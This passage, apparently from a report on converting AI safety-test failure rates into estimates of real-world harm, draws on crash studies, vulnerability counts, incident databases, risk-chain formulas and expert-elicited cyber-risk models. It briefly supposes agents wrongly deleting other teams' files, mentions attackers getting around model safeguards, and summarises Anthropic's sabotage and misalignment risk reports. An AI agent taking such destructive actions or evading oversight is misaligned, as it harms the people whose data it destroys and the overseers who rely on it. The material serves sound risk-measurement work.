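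These records also don't validate any test that Waymo ran beforehand. In one test, Waymo simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all the crashes when it took the place of the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. The record on the road is consistent with those scores, but researchers would need scores and crash rates for several systems to find out whether better simulation scores predict fewer crashes. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company published usable mileage. They counted 41 comparable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a former competitor, but couldn't tell whether that was many or few for the distance driven.

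### How well near misses predict crashes

Traffic researchers have long used near misses as a substitute for crashes, and they can check it against crash records. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from a study that fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors. It defined a near-crash as an event in which someone had to swerve or brake sharply to avoid a collision. Near-crashes were 10 to 15 times as common as crashes, and each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher crash rate.

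The number of crashes per near-crash, however, varied with the road surface, the bends in the road and the density of traffic. When the researchers added near-crashes to the crash data, every risk factor they examined looked less dangerous than it did from crashes alone. In medicine, effects on surrogate measures tended to be larger than effects on patients, so the error does not always go in the same direction.

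Near-crashes also differ from crashes in how often drivers tried to avoid the collision (95% versus 66%). This matters for judging safeguards because an alarm that woke drowsy drivers in time would turn some crashes into near-crashes, so the near-crash count could rise while the roads became safer. An AI company might see the same pattern if it counted how often a new monitor stopped agents just before they deleted something important.

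Other researchers have reached mixed conclusions. Jonasson and Rootzén examined the same 100-car data and found a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and actual crashes in which the driver hit the vehicle ahead. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* concludes that near-crashes are a practical substitute for crashes when studying events of moderate and high severity.

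A much larger data set shows that two rates can be associated without there being a reliable way to convert one into the other. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on road segments in Virginia and California. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, and both results were statistically significant. But the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with half as much hard braking would have about 15% fewer crashes in Virginia and 1% fewer in California. These figures also compare different roads, so they don't show what would happen if a city persuaded its drivers to brake less sharply.

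The number of near misses, or conflicts, in a traffic simulation depends heavily on the simulator. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) modelled the same intersection in four simulators and counted the conflicts in each.

| Simulator | Conflicts, morning peak | Conflicts, midday peak | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISSIM | 85 | 84 | 1% |
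| AIMSUN | 271 | 222 | 18% |
| PARAMICS | 427 | 209 | 51% |
| TEXAS | 2,178 | 1,359 | 38% |

All four show that the morning was worse, but by different amounts. This fits the view in *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) that near-miss measures are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. The percentage reductions in the table are unreliable too.

### Software flaws and attacks

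In software security, the number of recorded flaws is a proxy for harm. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the share of flaws that are exploited has stayed at 1.4%, the number exploited has at least doubled along with the total, from under 700 of fewer than 50,000 flaws to 1,400 of 100,000. The number of exploited flaws could still grow, because attackers may yet exploit flaws that became known only recently.

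The total is a poor measure of danger for a different reason. It counts only the flaws that people have found, and a flaw can exist for years before anyone finds it. A lower count could therefore mean better code or less searching. When AI tools find more flaws, the count rises even if the software is as safe as before, and the software becomes safer if companies fix those flaws promptly.

The 1.4% also limits what a developer can claim for an AI model that writes safer code. Suppose programmers using the old model would introduce 1,000 flaws, of which attackers would exploit 14. A new model that avoids 500 of the flaws at random would prevent about seven exploited flaws. If the model avoided only flaws that no attacker would use, it would prevent none. A model that avoided only the 14 would reduce the flaw count by 1.4% but eliminate the exploitation, at least until attackers turned to other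 flaws. The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure harm either, because one flaw may expose a single small company and another millions of people.

### Incident reports for chatbots and agents

The records for chatbots and agents are much thinner. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that criminals use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but say that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

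Two public collections cover AI harms of all kinds. For the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, people submit reports, mostly news stories, and editors group them into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses software to find similar events in the world's news. Developers can use both to spot kinds of harm that their tests don't cover. But the number of entries depends on what journalists report, so a rise may reflect more harm, more users or more interest in AI.

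Governments have begun to require reports from the companies themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and requires them to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

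The two laws define incidents differently. The EU's definition includes a death or serious harm to one person's health that an AI system led to directly or indirectly. California's mainly covers catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control. If someone died after following a chatbot's medical advice, the developer might have to report it in Europe but probably not in California. Definitions also change. In June 2025, NHTSA raised its threshold for reporting minor crashes involving driverless cars, which would lower the number of reports even if the cars drove as before.

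Incident records also don't show how much each model was used. Reward Hacking in the Wild collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, but has no count of the tasks that went well. If one model has 30 reported incidents and another has 10, the first still has fewer incidents per conversation if it was used in ten times as many. AI companies know how many conversations their models have, so they could supply that number far more easily than they could measure harm.

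A comparison group is harder to find. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 of them, or 10,000 in total, would die by suicide in a given year without it. Some of those 10,000 would have talked to the chatbot shortly before they died. If the chatbot raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent 100 deaths, and journalists could find tragic conversations in either case. A lawsuit might establish what happened to one person, but measuring the overall effect requires a comparison with similar people who used a different model or none.

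With a good comparison group, researchers don't have to prove what caused each case of harm. Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was probably the main contributor in only five of the 64 crashes, and possibly in another five, but they compared all 64 with the total for human drivers. In a randomised comparison of two models, an AI company could likewise count every serious outcome without deciding which ones the models had caused.

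A study of whether safety scores predict incident rates across models would also need many incidents. If the old model had 20 incidents in 10 million conversations and the new one had 10 in the same number, the measured reduction would be 50%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from a 77% reduction to a 7% increase. Waymo's injury comparison avoids this problem because it includes hundreds of crashes. Waymo also publishes the mileage, the crash identifiers and the category of each crash, so outside researchers can recalculate the result with a different baseline.

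## Risk models that combine scores, exposure and severity

Nobody has records of harm from chatbots and agents comparable to those for road traffic, so researchers have to estimate how much harm a lower failure rate prevents. A risk model does this by dividing the path from a failure to its consequences into steps and putting a number on each.

### The risk chain

The simplest risk model multiplies four factors:

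expected harm = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × severity

Suppose an AI agent handles 1 million tasks a year in which it could delete another team's files. It wrongly deletes files in 0.1% of these tasks, 5% of those deletions are permanent because there was no backup, and each permanent loss costs $2,000 on average. That makes 1,000 wrong deletions, 50 permanent losses and an expected harm of $100,000 a year. A new model that halves the failure rate lowers this to $50,000, provided the other three factors don't change. If the company trusts the new model more and gives it twice as many of these tasks, the expected harm is $100,000 again.

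*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, writes the chain with probabilities. If F is a failure, H is the event that the failure results in harm, and S is the severity of that harm, then

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | F, H]

where P(H | F) is the chance of harm given a failure and E[S | F, H] is the average severity when both occur. The framework credits this decomposition to Srivastava and Sah, who developed the theory and left testing it on data for later. It adds that all three terms belong to one configured system, meaning the model together with the controls around it. A developer that replaces the model may therefore have to estimate every term again, not only the failure rate.

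The chain leaves out harm that involves no failure. According to *R-BED*, a system can also do harm when it behaves as intended or when someone misuses it. If failures cause half of a system's total harm, halving them reduces the total by only 25%.

Multiplying averages can also understate risk when the factors rise together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts the formula that banks use for losses on loans, and warns that a skilled attacker who causes a large loss may also delete the logs needed to reverse it. Suppose an agent divides its tasks equally between two systems. In the first, it fails 1% of the time and each failure costs $100. In the second, it fails 3% of the time and each failure costs $10,000. Across the two systems, the failure rate averages 2% and the cost of a failure averages $5,050, which multiply to $101 per task.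 The actual expected loss is $150.50 per task, because the agent fails more often where failures cost more.

Exposure depends on where people use the system. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a train that detects people on the tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%, so it misses at most one in a million. That is one miss in 10,000 years on a line where 100 people a year step onto the tracks, but one in 10 years on a network where 100,000 people a year do.

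A risk figure also has to specify the period it covers. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same harm can look improbable per interaction and probable per year. If one conversation in 10 million leads to an injury and a chatbot has 100 million conversations a year, the expected number of injuries is ten a year, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. Halving the rate reduces the expected number to five, but it reduces the chance of at least one only to 99.3%. *CENTRY* (2026), another proposed risk model, avoids the ambiguity by defining AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified period.

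### Weighting failure rates by exposure

In their review of safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues also work through three calculations that start from test scores. The first multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the shares of real queries come from WildChat. This table gives the figures for Claude 3 Haiku as they appear in the paper's main text, with the result of applying the formula to each row.

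| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Printed result | Recalculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The last two printed results are wrong. The paper's appendix lists refusal rates of 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, so the main text seems to have swapped both the refusal rates and the results. With the appendix's rates, the formula gives 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence. With either set of rates, unrefused requests for sexual content are six to ten times as common as those for violence, but the printed table implies the reverse.

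Based on the appendix's figures, for every million queries, halving the failure rate in each category would avoid about 5,750 unrefused requests for sexual content, 600 for violence, and 5 or 6 for self-harm. These counts do not account for severity.

Exposure can also change which of two models looks safer. In the appendix, Claude 3 Opus refuses more often than Llama 3 8B in three of the four categories and on average. But Llama refuses 80% of requests for sexual content and Opus only 69%, and that category is by far the most common. When the categories are weighted by real queries, Llama's total is 0.0137 and Opus's is 0.0200, so Llama would leave about a third fewer harmful requests unrefused despite its lower average refusal rate on the test.

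The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as test prompts in the same category. Its shares come from WildChat users, who may differ from a company's customers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this sampling bias and present the result as a rough guide to relative exposure.

### From a failure rate to a legal bill

The second calculation adds severity, measured in money. It estimates what a medium-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo might pay each year for copyright violations.

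| Factor | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 1,000 daily users with 10 queries each | 3.65 million |
| Share of queries that attempt a relevant jailbreak | WildChat | 1% |
| Failure rate on such queries | HarmBench | 0.6% |
| Chance that a failure leads to a payment | Lawsuits divided by takedown notices | 0.2% |
| Payment | US damages awards, 2011 to 2020 | $31,591 |

Multiplying the first three factors gives 219 failures a year. Multiplying by the fourth gives 0.44 payments a year, or roughly one every two years, and an expected cost of about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor to the nearest power or half-power of ten and get about $10,000. Halving the failure rate would therefore save the platform $5,000 to $7,000 a year.

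Some of the other factors are far less certain than a 50% change in the failure rate. WildChat shows how many queries are jailbreak attempts, but not how many of those concern copyright, so the 1% figure includes all of them. If only one jailbreak attempt in 100 concerned copyright, the bill would be about $140. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out requests for copyrighted text that don't use a jailbreak.

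The $31,591 is probably too low to use for an expected cost, which has to count the rare, very large awards in full. It is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives those awards little weight. On that scale, Yu and colleagues put an award two standard deviations above the average at about $2.9 million. If the logarithms of the awards follow a normal distribution, the ordinary average is roughly $400,000, about 13 times the $31,591, and the expected bill rises to about $180,000 a year.

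### Two models with the same failure rate

The third calculation concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice. Its failure rates come from a small benchmark that Yu and colleagues built and ran themselves as a demonstration. They estimate monthly exposure as

E = N × f × π × q

where N is the 5.4 million teenagers thought to have used AI for such advice, f is an assumed number of interactions a month, π is the share using a given company's platform, and q is how common a particular problem is among teenagers. They multiply exposure by the average of severity times shortfall, where the shortfall is how far a model's replies fall below a standard for competent counselling. They call the result the burden. The table shows it for suicide attempts that cause injury.

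| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform share | 59% | 3% |
| Inadequate replies | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Interactions per month | 46,200 | 2,300 |
| Burden | 15,900 | 1,200 |
| Burden per interaction | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The two models gave inadequate replies equally often, but GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated burden is about 14 times as large, mainly because it has about 20 times as many interactions. Its burden per interaction is about a third lower, which the pass-or-fail rate doesn't show. An 8% cut in GPT-5.6 Sol's burden would therefore remove about as much as eliminating Claude Sonnet 5's entirely.

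Yu and colleagues say that the burden does not estimate the probability of harm, so it is not a count of injured teenagers. The calculation therefore leaves out the third factor in the risk chain. An AI evaluator scored the replies, and its scores exactly matched an expert's on 77% of the 30 items compared. The result is more useful for deciding where an improvement would reach the most people than for estimating how many it would protect.

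### Models built with experts

When no data exist for a step, researchers can ask experts to estimate it. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, did this for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each estimates annual damage as

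attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers first estimated these factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using case studies, crime statistics and reports from security companies. They then estimated how AI would change each one. For the chance of success, they divided an attack into steps from a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK, such as getting into a network and moving through it. They assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step and multiplied the chances together, so small changes at each step can compound. If AI raised the chance of success at each of five steps from 60% to 72%, the chance of completing the attack would rise from 7.8% to 19.3%.

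The test scores come from two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws for which companies paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and described each level of AI by the hardest task it could complete. Experts read a task's description and estimated, for example, how likely an attacker would be to get into a network with the help of an AI that could complete that task. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that the link between capabilities and risk is too complex to calculate directly, and that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement in such cases.

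The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor and level of AI, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. They then discussed their answers online and estimated again. With ten factors and five levels, each expert gave 50 sets of estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

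A Monte Carlo simulation then drew thousands of combinations of values from the experts' ranges and multiplied the values in each combination. The best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts. Their estimates reflected the possibility that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which removed some of the rare, very costly outcomes from the average.

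The results are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, which both human and simulated experts estimated, the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' figures. The two groups' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower. If their estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts and of the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. The human experts also disagreed with each other, especially about more capable AI. For one factor, an expert's estimate with AI was three times lower than the researchers' estimate without AI.

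Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can see which step they disagree about, which experts couldn't do from a general statement that AI raises cyber risk.

Their models also can't directly measure a safeguard's effect, because they assume attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a model with published weights. A developer that halved its failure rate on requests for hacking help would also have to estimate how many attackers would actually lose that help.

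### Risk stated in words

Anthropic mostly describes catastrophic risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk that the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

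The August report uses a risk chain. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it divides the risk into several kinds of misalignment and calculates the risk from each by multiplying the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that Anthropic's precautions fail to prevent. It then argues qualitatively that most of these terms are low. The arguments lead to a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased.

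Readers can't tell from these ratings how much the risk rose. The change from "very low" to "low" could be a doubling or a hundredfold increase. They also can't tell whether the whole estimate rose or only its upper end. If Anthropic had first given a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and later widened it to 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 (both ranges are invented here), readers could see that only the upper end had changed.

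Verbal ratings have an advantage for events that have never happened, because they don't suggest that anyone has measured the risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires its risk reports to analyse the risk that remains after precautions and explain whether the benefits justify it, but not to give a numerical estimate. Outsiders can still dispute a verbal rating. METR reviewed the part of the February report on automated research and concluded that it did not adequately support a rating of "very low". Without a stated size for "very low", though, it is hard to tell how large a risk the two sides are arguing about.

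Scoring risks is a compromise between describing them in words and measuring them, but the scores can be misleading. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's method, which multiplies ratings for a hazard's likelihood, its severity and how easily people can detect or control it to get a score from 1 to 64. Suppose each rating runs from 1 to 4 and each step in likelihood stands for a tenfold difference. Lowering the likelihood rating from 4 to 3 would then cut the score by 25% but the risk by 90%.

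### A worked translation

Imagine that a chatbot has a billion conversations a year, and in 1 in 10,000 of them the user asks for dangerous instructions, such as how to combine certain drugs. A new model lowers the failure rate on a test of such requests from 2% to 1%. If the test rates hold in use, the calculation begins

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 × (2% − 1%) = 1,000 fewer failures a year

Nobody knows how often such a failure injures someone. If the rate is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the new model prevents between 10 injuries a year and one every ten years.

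The failure rate in use may also differ from the rate in testing. Suppose the company has measured the old model's 2% rate in real traffic and forecasts 1% for the new model. The forecast could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which is the median error in OpenAI's forecasts. The new rate would then be between 0.67%, which avoids 1,333 failures, and 1.5%, which avoids 500. If the actual rate were more than double the forecast, the new model would fail more often than the old one.

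Some users who no longer get the instructions will find them elsewhere. There seems to be no good measurement of how many, so we assume that 20% to 80% do, and that the instructions are just as dangerous from another source. The new model then keeps between 80% and 20% of its benefit.

| Factor | Low estimate | High estimate | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures avoided | 500 | 1,333 | 2.7 |
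| Share of users who don't find the instructions elsewhere | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Chance that a failure injures someone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Injuries avoided per year | 0.01 | 10.7 | 1,067 |

The chance of injury contributes the most uncertainty. The full range overstates the uncertainty because all three factors are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest at once. If each range is a 90% interval, the errors are independent, and the logarithm of each factor follows a normal distribution, the combined 90% interval runs from about 0.03 to 3.8 injuries avoided, a 135-fold range.

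A bigger or more realistic test would hardly narrow the interval, which would still be about 123-fold even if the company knew both failure rates exactly. If researchers instead narrowed the estimated chance of injury from a 100-fold range to a tenfold one, the interval would shrink to about 17-fold. For this product, studying what happens to people after bad replies would help much more than testing thousands of extra prompts.

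The new model may also refuse people with good reasons to ask, such as someone who has already taken two drugs and wants to know whether to call an ambulance. Suppose there are 1 million such conversations a year, the new model refuses an extra 1% of them, or 10,000, and between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 of those refusals leads to an injury. The extra refusals would then cause between 0.01 and 1 injury a year. These figures are assumptions too. At the high end, the refusals would cause more injuries than the new model prevents if it prevents fewer than one a year, which is well within the range above. A company that reports only the fall from 2% to 1% can't rule out that its new model leads to slightly more injuries than the old one.

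### Whether such numbers give false precision

Critics object that multiplying guesses produces a figure that only looks scientific. Yu and colleagues cite an argument by Dobbe that probabilistic risk assessment, the engineering tradition these models come from, may not suit AI at all. It works best when parts break at random, whereas AI failures often arise from complicated interactions between people, organisations and software. A well-calculated figure could therefore reassure people while missing those failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that the traditional method assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is hard to do for language models because people use them for almost anything.

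Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear plants and aircraft are also complex and fail in unforeseen ways. Engineers in those industries treat risk estimates as incomplete. They use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk, then add safety margins and other kinds of analysis. This is a good defence of using estimates in that way, although AI researchers rarely have the same model for long, whereas engineers can study the same pump for decades.

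The critics are right that nobody should release a model because a calculation like the one above gives 0.3 injuries instead of 0.5. But a developer that skips the calculation and presents a 50% lower failure rate as 50% less harm is still guessing. It assumes that the test rates hold in use, that exposure stays the same, that the remaining failures are no more dangerous than the old ones, that nobody finds the instructions elsewhere, and that extra refusals do no damage. Readers who see only the percentage can't dispute these assumptions one at a time.

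A relative reduction avoids one large uncertainty, which is the share of failures that injure someone. If that share is the same for each model, it cancels out, and halving the failures halves the injuries whether the share is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The other assumptions don't cancel out. For example, if between 20% and 80% of the affected users find the instructions elsewhere, a true 50% reduction in failures reduces injuries by only 10% to 40%. Someone deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost also needs to know the absolute reduction in injuries.

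Developers can reduce false precision by publishing ranges and using the cautious end of each. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* suggests deliberately overestimating risk by using an upper confidence bound for the probability of harm. For a claimed improvement, the cautious figure is the lower bound on the harm avoided. In the worked example, that would be 0.03 injuries avoided a year, before subtracting any harm from extra refusals.

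### What a report of a safety gain should state

Readers could work out most of what a safety gain means for harm, or see what is missing, if developers stated the following:

1. The test and its version, what it counts as a failure, and the exact systems tested, including any filters around the model.
2. The baseline, and whether it is what users would otherwise have.
3. Both failure rates for each category of request, with the number of prompts and confidence intervals.
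4. Where the prompts came from, and which risks the test leaves out.
5. How accurately the grader scored each system, checked against human labels.
6. How often each category occurs in real use, over what period and among which users.
7. The change in the failure rate in real use, or a forecast of it and the size of past forecasting errors.
8. The harm that the test is a surrogate for, with a range for how often a failure causes it and how severe it is.
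9. The change in refusals of legitimate requests, and any assumption about users who turn elsewhere.
10. The resulting range for the absolute harm avoided, and the factor that contributes most to its width.
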